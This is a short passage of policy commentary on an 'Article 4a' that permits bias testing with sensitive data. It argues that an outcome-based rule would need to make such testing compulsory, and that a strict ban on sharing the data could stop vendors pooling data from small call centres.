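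Article 4a allows this testing but does not require it, so an outcome-based rule would have to make it compulsory. The article also forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties. Read strictly, that would prevent a vendor from pooling data from several small call centres, which may be the only way to get enough employees for a reliable result.
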